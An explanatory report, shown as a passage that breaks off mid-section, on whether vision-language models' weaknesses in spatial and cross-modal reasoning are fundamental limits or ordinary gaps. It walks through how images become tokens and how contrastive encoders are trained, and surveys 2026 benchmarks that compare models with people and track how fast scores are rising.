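# Is multimodal reasoning a fundamental obstacle for AI models, or a gap that scaling and engineering will close?

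## What is multimodal reasoning, and what would make a limit on it fundamental?

Multimodal reasoning means drawing conclusions from more than one kind of input, most often a picture and a question in words. The systems that attempt it are vision-language models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which take text and images (often video too) as input and answer in text. Research on them often focuses on two abilities. Spatial reasoning means working out positions, distances, shapes, viewpoints and how objects fit together, in two or three dimensions. Cross-modal reasoning means combining or translating information between kinds of input, as when a student solves a geometry problem that states one angle in the text and marks the other on the diagram. The best of these models can prove hard theorems but still fail some visual tasks that most people find easy. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame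 the way people build and train the models, while others think vision is just an area where progress came later.

### The cup, the newspaper and the apple core

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a collection of visual questions that draws on children's textbooks and development tests, includes a puzzle in which three winding lines cross one another as they lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured rubbish bins. The question is which item goes into which bin. A person follows one line at a time through the crossings and reads off the colour at the end. The cup belongs in the blue bin, the newspaper in the yellow and the apple core in the green. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got the newspaper right but swapped the other two. Its written working plausibly describes the cup's line as going left from its dot, curving down the outside, running along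 the bottom and coming up at the green bin, but at some crossing the description slipped from one line onto another. General knowledge doesn't help here, because only the lines connect each item with a colour.

Chen and colleagues also show a different kind of failure. A model was shown a series of octagons, each with eight coloured segments, and had to pick the next one. It listed the colours, proposed that the brown pair moves two places anticlockwise at each step, and chose the option that fitted this rule. The rule was wrong, but judging by its written working, the model had read the colours correctly.

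The bins seem to be a problem of perception, and the octagons a problem of reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' mistakes more finely. One of its questions asks whether a car would fit between two parked cars. By the paper's definitions, misjudging the width of the gap is a perception error, because the gap is visible in the picture. Judging the widths of the gap and the car correctly but still drawing the wrong conclusion is a reasoning error. The paper places a third category, "latent inference", between these two. It covers mistakes about things the picture only implies, such as how many objects are behind an obstacle or what happened a moment earlier.

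An answer alone does not reveal which kind of error produced it. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, therefore ask a model to describe a puzzle as if to someone who cannot see it, and then to solve it, all in one response. They compare the description with one that people have verified. The chance of a right answer then splits up:

P(right) = P(good description) × P(right | good description) + P(bad description) × P(right | bad description)

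The model needs better vision if its descriptions are rarely good, and better reasoning if its answers are wrong even when its descriptions are good. A companion experiment gives the model the verified description and measures how much that helps. The paper limits its claims about the method because a model may use a detail that it left out of its description.

They also had to leave out the puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes, because any text description would lose information or risk giving away the transformation. The bins have the same problem, since a description that states where each line goes already contains the solution. Following a line through a tangle requires seeing and reasoning at the same time, and much of the dispute concerns tasks like that.

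### How a picture becomes an answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a convenient example because it has few parts. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from an existing image encoder, an existing language model and a small network connecting them. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes this arrangement as typical.

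Software first brings the picture to 336 by 336 pixels. It then cuts the picture into small squares, or patches, a method that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues established in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The reason is cost. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, compares every item in its input with every other. This picture has 112,896 pixels, and comparing them all with one another would take about 12.7 billion comparisons in every layer. A picture H pixels high and W wide, in patches P pixels on a side, gives

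N = HW / P²

patches. With P = 14 that is 336 × 336 / 196 = 576, a grid of 24 by 24, and the comparisons fall to about 332,000.

Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 588 numbers. A simple learned step turns these into a list of 1,024 numbers. Because the list is longer than the input, this step need not lose any information. (Shrinking a large photograph to 336 pixels, however, permanently destroys fine detail.) The network then adds a position embedding to each list, which is another set of numbers that marks the patch's place in the row-by-row sequence. Before training, these embeddings contain no information that patch 25 lies directly beneath patch 1. The network has to learn every spatial relation between patches during training, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out.

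The 576 lists pass through the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into lists of numbers. Its layers mix information between patches, so the list for a patch of table top may also reflect the mug standing on it. A connector, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a two-layer network, then converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The resulting 576 lists, one for each small patch of the image, are called visual tokens, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. It then generates its answer one token at a time, as it does for text alone. Each token depends on the image, the question and the text generated so far, including any reasoning tokens, which are text the model generates before its answer.

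The cup's line runs through many patches, and where two lines cross inside one patch, the tokens have to preserve which piece going in connects to which piece coming out. The model can name the wrong bin because the encoder lost that information, leaving the language model to guess, or because the language model failed to use it at one of the crossings or to put the result into words correctly.

Larger pictures need more tokens. Liu and colleagues cut them into tiles of the size the encoder accepts, encode each tile separately and add a shrunken copy of the whole picture for context. At 576 tokens each, four tiles and the copy make 2,880 visual tokens, the maximum per image in the experiments of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a study of how many visual tokens a model can do without.

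### What an encoder learns from captions

The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They used contrastive training, in which an image encoder and a text encoder learn together to give matching images and captions similar numbers.

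Take a batch of N pairs. There are N × N ways of putting an image with a caption, and N of these are right. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Write s_ij for the similarity of image i and caption j (the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers) and τ for a scaling factor that the model also learns. Image i then contributes the loss

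−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

which is small when the image's own caption beats the other captions in the batch. Each caption contributes a corresponding term over the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, or more than a billion pairings at every step.

They had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. Training it to match texts with images, which they describe as a potentially easier task, was much more efficient. An easier task may also leave more unlearned. In *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, Trott describes a hypothesis from researchers who studied spatial prepositions. Suppose an image shows a mug under a table. The batch will rarely contain another caption that differs only in saying "on" instead of "under". An encoder can therefore find the right caption from the mug and the table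 alone, without learning to represent which is on top.

### Adding vision late or early

Attaching an image encoder to a trained language model is quick. Liu and colleagues used 558,000 image-text pairs to fit the connector linking the two, then 665,000 examples of instructions about images to train the language model to use the connector's output. Training took about a day on eight GPUs.

The alternative is native multimodal pre-training, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines as training a single model from scratch on images and text together, so that both share its capacity throughout, without a separate alignment step afterwards. Developers have been moving in this direction, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) gives Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all from Chinese companies, as examples.

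When to start mixing text and images in training is a separate choice from where the image encoder comes from. Youtu-VL 2.0 mixes text and images throughout its training but starts from an encoder that somebody else had already trained. Kimi K3's developers train the encoder from scratch with the language model. A recent model in Google's Gemma family has no encoder and feeds image patches directly into the language model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that a conventional encoder combines three things a designer could choose separately: knowledge from its earlier training, parameters that only visual tokens use, and a position before the point where image and text are combined.

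*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared the two schedules under a fixed data budget. Early mixing did less harm to the prediction of ordinary text, while late mixing gave better predictions of captions. The caption advantage shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of model size, so a model four times as large would keep about half of it, but the harm to text stayed the same as models grew. If the trend continues, it favours early mixing for the largest models, but the largest model in the study had only 3.5 billion parameters.

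Early mixing doesn't change the training signal, which in the set-ups of *More Than Seeing* and of Brown and colleagues comes only from predicting text. A model trained this way learns things about an image only because they help it predict the words that follow.

### Three senses of "fundamental"

People use the word "fundamental" loosely, for at least three different claims. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) reserve it for failures that are usually intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks. Yet their survey also applies it to failures that other researchers trace to the training objective, which developers can change without changing the architecture.

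A limit of a part is something that one component cannot represent however much training it gets. *Where's the Chicken?* (Pyo and Chiang, 2026) gives an example. The comparing step of a transformer ignores order, so without position embeddings the network cannot tell "the chick is in front of the cup" from "the cup is in front of the chick". No amount of data would fix this, but position embeddings do, and every model discussed here has some way of marking position. Current criticism is less absolute. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) and *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* blame spatial failures on CLIP-style encoders and the flattening of the image grid into a single row. Experiments are needed to determine whether either sets a limit.

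One way to check is to train a probe, a small separate model that reads a fact from another model's internal numbers. If a probe can detect from the encoder's output whether two circles overlap, the encoder has kept that fact and the fault lies later in the model. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion in *Vision language models are blind* for simple geometric puzzles, using models that are now more than two years old.

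A limit of the recipe is a failure that more of the same data, size and training would leave in place. The mug under the table would be an example. According to Trott, only about 0.2% of captions in the training data contain prepositions like "under". With ten times as much data, but the same mix and objective, a model could match images to captions just as easily without using these words. Fixing the failure would require a different recipe. One proposal adds false captions that use nearly the same words as the true one, so that the model has to distinguish "the horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" from a version with the animals swapped. Chen and colleagues partly support this view, writing that basic visual skills may require new architectures or training methods, and not just more parameters.

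The strongest claim is that some failures are a limit of the approach, which no model taught mainly from text and captioned images would overcome. Song and colleagues report the argument for it, which is that people acquire their basic mental skills by acting in a physical and social world, whereas language models learn passively from text. Captioned images add something, but Trott notes that most vision-language models are still passive, since they do not explore a room or push a vase to see what happens. Chen and colleagues argue that a person matches two contours directly, while a model converts them into words, which are too coarse for the task. Trott thinks that contact with the world probably matters, but grants that a model could pick up many of the same associations from enough text.

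The opposing view is that the gap is an ordinary one, which larger models, more data and routine engineering will close as they have closed others. Earlier results in computer vision support this view. Convolutional networks, the older design for vision, had the two-dimensional layout of images built into every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed nearly all of that structure from their network. It did somewhat worse with modest amounts of data but caught up or pulled ahead with very large amounts, and they concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Radford and colleagues likewise found that CLIP improved smoothly and predictably with computing power. However, both results come mostly from recognising what a picture shows. Recognition doesn't require skills such as tracing a line, so it remains open how far these results apply to tasks that do.

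These claims differ in how much of the present design would have to change. A limit of a part may be absolute for that part and still go away when somebody replaces it. Overcoming a limit of the recipe would take new data or a new objective. Only a limit of the approach would be an obstacle for the whole line of research.

### What each view predicts

| View | Larger models, same recipe | Targeted training | Tools | New tests |
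|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of a part | No gain on the affected tasks until developers replace the part | Little gain while the part stays | Code that works on the pixels directly gets round the part | Models that share the part fail alike; models without it do not |
| Limit of the recipe | Little or no gain | Large gain, which carries over to related tasks | Some help, while the unaided weakness remains | Failures wherever the training data or objective gave no reason to learn the skill |
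| Limit of the approach | Gains mainly on what captions describe | Gains on the trained task, with little carry-over | Help where words or code can express the problem | The gap reopens with each unfamiliar test, except for models that learned from video or action |
| Ordinary gap | Steady gains | Quick gains, which later models show without special training | Help that later models need less and less | Low scores at first, then a rise with each generation |

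Public evidence is hard to place in the column on larger models because companies tend to change size, data, encoder and training method together. Brown and colleagues trained their own models from scratch because published ones differ in too many ways to compare. So when a new release beats its predecessor on a spatial test, people who hold the ordinary view can cite the result as support, but so can people who believed the recipe had a limit and think the company has changed the recipe.

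Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a chosen task. Its results tell us more about whether the approach is limited if we also test the model on other tasks. A model that solves tangles of lines after fine-tuning on thousands of them may have learned only about tangles. If it also gets better at reading metro maps, a limit of the approach looks less likely.

Tools raise a different difficulty because they can do the part of the task being tested. Suppose that the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, lets the model write a short program that follows the cup's line pixel by pixel to the blue bin. That is enough for anyone who only wants the right bin, but the program did the tracing that the task was meant to test. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues treat tool use as a bundle for a related reason. A model with tools gains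 the ability to crop and rotate the image, extra computation and the ability to run code all together, so we can't tell from a better score which of them helped.

New tests guard against the possibility that developers trained their models on the old ones. But a low score on a new test is weak evidence for any limit, because people who design such tests look for questions that current models get wrong. How long the scores stay low, and whether models score low again on the next test of the same style, are more informative.

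The claim that the approach has a limit is the easiest of these to refute and the hardest to confirm. One model trained mainly on text and captioned images would refute it by matching people on new spatial tests without tools, but no number of failures would confirm it, because a better training method might still succeed. The word "mainly" is the weak point, because once a model's training also includes video or practice in simulated worlds, both sides can claim its successes. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute if the company does not disclose its training data.

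## What do the best models still get wrong?

The best vision-language models of late 2026 still make visual mistakes that most people would not. They misjudge what a picture implies about the scene, lose track of a room when the camera moves, and sometimes miss easy questions that they usually get right. Three tests from October and November 2026 measured these failures by comparing current models with people on the same questions. Two other tests, on cluttered photographs and furniture assembly, cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date.

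### What a picture implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the test with the car and the parking gap, comes from Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and Elorian, an AI start-up. It has 522 questions, 288 about single images and 234 about video clips. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 15% passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected any question that could be answered from a sharp close-up of the right spot, needed special knowledge, or had a disputed answer.

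| Area | Typical question | Number | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | What happened just before this, or what happens next? | 134 | 58.2% | 97.0% |
| Space and physics | What would fit, and what can somebody else see from there? | 176 | 53.6% | 94.9% |
| Social understanding | What does this person want, or who is in charge? | 110 | 46.1% | 89.1% |
| Patterns and context | Which rule does the scene follow, and what would a change do to it? | 102 | 55.6% | 89.2% |
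| All | | 522 | 53.6% | 93.1% |

One picture shows a stop sign and a shop front with a "WAL-MART" sign above it. Asked whether the letter T would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered yes, because the two line up vertically. In the real scene the stop sign is not under the letter, though the two may line up in the flat picture.

Another question is which way the wind is blowing, judging from a striped flag. The right answer is towards the camera. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered right to left across the frame on each of three attempts. In both cases, the models seem to confuse a direction on the flat picture with a direction in space.

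Models answer in their own words, and another model checks each answer against a human-written list of points. An answer counts only if it meets every point. Twenty people scored 93.1% under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting, and 20 of the 25 models in the paper stayed below 40%. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had moved into first place on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4%. Both scores have a margin of about four points, so the two models are effectively level. Models score closer to people when they can use tools to crop and zoom, but they still score lower.

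The questions do depend on the pictures, since GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% when Guo and colleagues removed them. The human score is probably a little too high, because the reviewers kept only questions on which they all agreed, and other people will tend to agree on those as well. A few questions also test caution more than visual perception. When asked what caused a pile of debris, GPT-6 Astra answered that it was an earthquake, while the reference answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause. Questions like that could hardly explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

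Guo and colleagues also sorted the errors. They took 8,573 first attempts that 24 models got wrong and had Claude Opus 5 label the main cause of each. It put 53% down to perception, 41% to latent inference (about things that the picture only implies) and just 5% to reasoning. The most common single causes were:

- missing the decisive cue (21%)
- misidentifying an object, a person or somebody's role (20%)
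- misjudging size, distance or fit (12%)
- misreading which way something faces (12%)
- taking an overlap on the flat picture for alignment in space (9%)

The figure for reasoning is less reliable than it looks. Claude Opus 5 was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and GPT-6 Astra's answers average only 40 tokens. A model that read the picture correctly but reasoned badly could easily give the same short answer as one that misread the picture. *VRIQ* has the model describe the picture before solving the puzzle, which separates the two kinds of error better.

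Most errors on images (66%) are in perception, while most errors on video (57%) are in latent inference. The most common mistake on video is missing the moment or detail that determines the answer. This may partly explain why social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, since three quarters of the social questions use video. When asked in one social question who would be served next at an ice-cream stand, GPT-6 Astra picked a woman who was already being served.

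### The same room from another angle

A person who walks around a room knows that the lamp hasn't moved just because it now appears to the left of the sofa. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make this kind of judgment. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four computer-generated views of a room. Three show the same room, and the fourth shows it with one thing changed. The model has to pick the odd view out and explain its choice.

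In one example, two of the four views show a basketball. A third shows the place where the ball should be, but the place is empty, so this view contradicts the others. The fourth is consistent with the first two because it points in a different direction. To tell these last two views apart, a model has to work out where the ball would appear from each camera position.

| Change | What differs in the odd view | GPT-6 Astra Pro | People |
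|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two objects have traded places | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| Detail | An object has a different colour, material, shape or identity | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Mirror | The layout of the room is reflected | 64.4% | 95.0% |
| Delete | An object is gone | 61.4% | 98.0% |
| Move | An object stands somewhere else | 27.2% | 71.6% |
| Rotate | An object has turned by 30 to 90 degrees | 7.2% | 76.0% |
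| All | | 39.7% | 83.3% |

The human baseline comes from ten people who had not seen the questions before, with one answer per question. GPT-6 Astra Pro was well ahead of the other five models, which scored between 14% and 24%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions, because moves and rotations make up 60% of them. If all six kinds of change counted equally, GPT-6 Astra Pro would score about 56% and people about 89%. That gap is still wide, but most of it comes from two kinds of change, and the model is close to people on swaps.

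A score of 7% where guessing gives 25% means that something draws the model towards a wrong view. Cao and colleagues deliberately gave many questions a decoy, which is a view of the unchanged room that looks different because an object is out of frame or newly visible. In a pilot with 100 questions, they replaced the decoy with a clear frontal view for four of the six kinds of change. GPT-6 Astra Pro then answered every question about swaps and deletions correctly, and nearly every question about changes of detail. Its score on moves rose from below 30% to above 60%.

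So the model can spot a change when it has a clear view to compare with, but it has trouble telling a change in the room from a change of camera. The pilot doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the decoy and how much from adding a good reference view, because the replacement did both at once. Cao and colleagues had also studied the errors of five earlier models, not including GPT-6 Astra Pro, when they designed the decoys, so the test leans towards known weaknesses.

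They also checked the models' explanations. Across the six models, 30% of the correct choices lacked valid evidence, for example because the explanation described something that was not in the picture. Counting only well-supported answers lowers GPT-6 Astra Pro's score from 39.7% to 34.9%. The people gave no explanations, so it is fairer to compare their 83.3% with the model's 39.7%. Fine-tuning on similar questions helps a small open model, but it still scores far below people.

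These rooms are all artificial. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real images of rooms, tabletops and streets. A model gets several views of a scene and a list of objects, and must give a three-dimensional box for each object, with its orientation and its position and size in metres. One score covers the relative layout, such as which objects are neighbours and which is further left, and is corrected for what a random layout would get. The other covers real sizes and distances.

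GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4% on layout and 58.7% on measurements. No other model exceeded 42% on measurements, and all 18 models did better on layout.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether this affects navigation by showing the models views of a room and asking for a path around the furniture to a target. GPT-6 Astra's paths succeeded 30.3% of the time, even though the scoring corrected the overall distance for them. In a related experiment, where models planned from a map of the room, replacing a model's own map with a correct one raised success by 55 to 70 percentage points, so the models could plan a route fairly well when the map was accurate.

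*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in older models. Its 1,400 questions use cluttered real-world pictures containing an average of 21 objects, more than half of them partly hidden. The questions cover relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional shape. When given four options per question, the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9% and people scored 87.6%. GPT-5-mini's best category was relative position (62.7%) and its worst was size and scale (44.8%).

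When Wasi and colleagues removed the answer options, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%. The human score fell to 64.9%, a large drop for tasks that are supposed to be easy. Human scores depend on the test's format as well as on the skill being tested, so a gap between models and people measured with multiple-choice questions may not hold for open-ended ones.

### Following parts through time

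In video, models must also keep track of objects as they move. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people assembling furniture. Two table legs can look identical, so the only way to tell them apart is to follow each one, even when hands or panels cover it.

The test has 602 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 257 mark parts at one moment and ask which part is which at a later one. Another 155 are about the order in which parts were joined, and 103 are about which connection came first, last or next. The remaining 87 ask whether two parts touch in the finished piece.

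People answered 94.2% of the questions correctly. The best open model, InternVL3-78B, got 41.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 37.7%. Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations of successors. This was a serious weakness then, and newer models can be tested on the same task, but these scores don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

The video half of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is the closest substitute for a tracking test of current models, although most of its questions are not about tracking. GPT-6 Astra got 51.1% on video, while people got 91.9%. Of the 25 models, 23 did worse on video than on images, and the average drop across all 25 was 7.3 points. Errors about motion or the order of events made up 12% of the failures on video and 4% on images.

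Part of this weakness comes from what the models receive. The test software gives GPT-6 Astra still frames rather than the video itself, at two per second up to a maximum of 500. A typical clip of a little over a minute yields about 150 frames, but the longest, at 28 minutes, yields only one frame every three or four seconds. A quick hand movement can fall between two frames. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 10 frames to 500, GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points. A failure caused by missing frames is a matter of cost and engineering, and is little evidence of whether a model can follow what it does see. But models that took in the video file directly did no better. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 34.8% on video and 47.2% on images.

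### Getting easy questions right every time

The failures so far are on tasks that current models get wrong most, or nearly most, of the time. On easier questions, the best models are usually but not always right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

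The test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three close variants, which might change the names, layout or objects but keep the task the same. There are 316 questions with pictures and 228 with only text. The models can't use tools.

The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. The stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. The five models average 85.8% on this measure.

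Kelly and colleagues estimate that chance from six attempts at each question. If c of the six are right, the chance that four attempts drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of n. This gives 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for anything less. The score for a family is the product of the four questions' scores. A model with 23 right answers out of 24 therefore gets only 1/3 for that family. The final figure is the average over all 136 families.

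How bad is 85.8%? Suppose that every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of all the others. The chance of 16 successes in a row would be p¹⁶:

| Success on one attempt | Expected on 16 attempts, if errors were independent |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98% | 72% |

The real average is well above all three, and the same holds for the best single model. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% per attempt and 92.4% on the strict measure, where we would expect 70% if errors were independent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%.

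The models are more reliable than their rate of single errors suggests because the errors cluster. A model gets most families right every time and makes its mistakes on a few. For somebody using the model, this is good news on most questions and bad news on the rest, because asking again is less likely to correct a mistake than it would be if mistakes were random. Still, the clustering is not complete. Each of the top five models got at least one answer right in every family, so no family defeated any of them entirely. (With answers like "four mugs", some of those successes may be luck.)

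The comparison with people is less clear than the name of the test suggests. Four people tried each original question once, using only pen and paper, and the researchers kept a question only if at least three got it right. People were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining questions, so the best models are more accurate than a single person on a single attempt. Nobody gave people 16 attempts at each question, as the models had, so there is no human figure for the strict measure. People's errors may be occasional lapses of attention, in which case people would also often fail to answer a question correctly 16 times in a row.

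Most of the models' remaining errors are failures of visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. Only 58% of the questions include pictures, so the models answered questions with pictures wrongly at least about twice as often as questions without them. Faisal reports that 31% of all wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% were miscounts. Extra reasoning also helps much less on visual questions than on text questions.

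These shares are for questions that Kelly and colleagues chose because models had failed them. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it, and a variant only if at least one of seven had. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. But 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so newer models were still failing questions chosen because earlier models had failed them.

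### What the failures share

Models make many of their mistakes when they have to infer a three-dimensional scene from a flat picture. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, 49% of the errors on images come from misreading orientation, misjudging size or distance, or mistaking overlap for alignment. In *Same Space or Not*, 83% of GPT-6 Astra Pro's wrong answers involve moves or rotations. Measurements in metres are the weak half of Wu and colleagues' reconstructions. Faisal reports two groups of errors from *Humanity's First Exam*, and the larger involves position, direction and path.

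A model that perceived depth and orientation perfectly would still make many of the errors in these tests. Counting mugs doesn't require a sense of depth, and neither does noticing who is already being served.

The mistakes are also systematic. Models from three companies gave the same wrong answer about the flag nine times out of nine. Elorian picked that example to make a point, but broader results show the same pattern. Five of the six models in *Same Space or Not* scored below chance, and errors in *Humanity's First Exam* cluster in particular families. When at least five models failed a question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, typically 80% of them failed for the same labelled cause. That figure may be inflated, because the labels came partly from the question itself.

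Shared errors suggest a shared cause, but there are several possible explanations. Competing companies use similar components and training data, so a limitation in either would show up in all their models. The errors could also reflect an ordinary gap, if judging orientation is harder to learn than recognising objects and every company has reached roughly the same stage.

The best models have become good at recognition and rough layout. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1% on judging which things are nearer and 87.9% on matching points between views. It identifies swapped objects almost as well as people do. Its successor correctly answers nearly 98% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on the first attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as the best model yet at operating a computer and a web browser.

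The model also does well in unfamiliar environments, at least simple ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry its own notes forward, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. But the model still gets about half of the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* wrong.

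## How fast are the failures disappearing?

Scores are rising fast on visual tests that researchers have repeated with successive generations of models. In May 2026, the best model was well below people at drawing floor plans from photographs, but by October the best model was level with them. Over ten months, the best score at spotting mistakes in flat-pack furniture rose from 28% to 80%. The leading models trail people by nearly 40 points on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, but that test is too new to show how fast the gap is closing.

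### Floor plans from photographs

*Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026 by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, tests the ability to combine views taken from different positions. For example, one photograph of a flat might show a kitchen with a door on the left, and another might show a hall with several doors. A person has to combine the two views to work out whether the kitchen opens onto the hall.

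A model gets about 20 interior photographs of a flat and must draw the floor plan in a strict format, with a dot for each room and a line for each doorway. It does this for 50 flats in a row. A notepad carries over from one flat to the next, so the model can record which strategies worked and which layouts are common.

The score combines six comparisons between the model's plan and the true one:

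| What the scoring compares | Weight |
|---|---|
| Which rooms connect to which | 50% |
| How many doors each room has | 20% |
| How densely the rooms connect overall | 10% |
| Number of rooms | 10% |
| Number of doors | 5% |
| Orientation | 5% |

The first of these is a Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of overlap between two sets. If A is the set of connections in the true plan and B the set in the model's plan, it is

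J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of connections that appear in both plans, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Take a flat where the hall opens onto a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom. A model gets the first three right but draws the bathroom as opening off the bedroom. Three connections appear in both plans and five appear in at least one, so J is 3/5, or 0.6. The model still has the right number of rooms and doors. A single misplaced door is therefore expensive on the measure that counts most, and free on the ones that only count things.

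That matches where the models differed in May. All of them scored about 90% on the number of rooms, but the weaker ones scored lower on how the rooms connect.

Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random baseline gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1. If the random baseline has a raw score of r, a linear rescaling would be

score = (raw score − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0.5 then means halfway from random to perfect, which is different from getting half of the doors right.

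When the test came out, the three leading models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. By late October, the same three companies had all done much better:

| Company | Leading model in May | Score | Best model by late October | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.245 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.362 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
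| People | | | | 0.586 |

Smaller models improved too. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than the random baseline, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.330, which would have put it second in May. But the rise was uneven, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 0.145, well below the version before it.

Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting models by release date and found a rise of about 0.04 a month. Dividing the gap between GPT-5.5's score and the human score by that rate gives the number of months it should have taken to close.

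(0.586 − 0.362) / 0.04 = 5.6 months

Counting from May, this gives a date between mid-October and mid-November, and Gemini 4 Carbon drew level by late October. That agreement is partly circular, because Gemini 4 Carbon's own score helped to determine the slope of the line. The line also can't slope downwards, because it includes only models that set a record, which leaves out models like Claude Opus 4.8. Still, the best score did rise by more than 60% in about half a year.

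It is less clear whether the models have caught up with people, because the human score comes from only 12 of the 50 flats. If flats vary equally in difficulty for people and models, an average over 12 is about twice as uncertain as one over 50 (the square root of 50/12 is 2.04). The 12 may also be easier or harder than the rest, so it would be fairer to compare Gemini 4 Carbon with people on those 12 alone.

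People are also far from perfect on this task. Working out a floor plan from 20 photographs is hard, and some doors may not be visible in any of them. Matching human performance here therefore differs from matching it on questions people find easy, like those in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

The scoring also leaves out some of what makes a floor plan useful. It accepts a plan in any of four rotations or their mirror images, so a model loses no points for putting every room on the wrong side of the hall. Penalising mirror images would change little by itself, because a mirrored plan has the same rooms and connections, and only orientation, worth 5%, could detect the difference. The models also have to show the relative sizes of rooms, but none of the six comparisons measures size.

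So Blueprint-Bench mostly measures whether a model knows which rooms connect. Current models already do well at something close to this, since they were better at layout than at measurements in Wu and colleagues' reconstructions. A version that scored whether models get left and right correct, and the length of each wall, might well show a gap that this one doesn't.

### Mistakes in flat-pack furniture

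Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, developed its furniture test by trial and error. Its *rip classic benchmarks* describes an early attempt, in which staff at a team offsite ordered a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave models the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step in which each part first appears.

The researchers also tried acting as the AI's robot, asking a model what to do next and following its instructions almost to the letter. The results were often chaotic, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI recalls in Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026), a Greek news report. Burnham prefers the idea a colleague eventually came up with, which was to have the AI find the mistakes.

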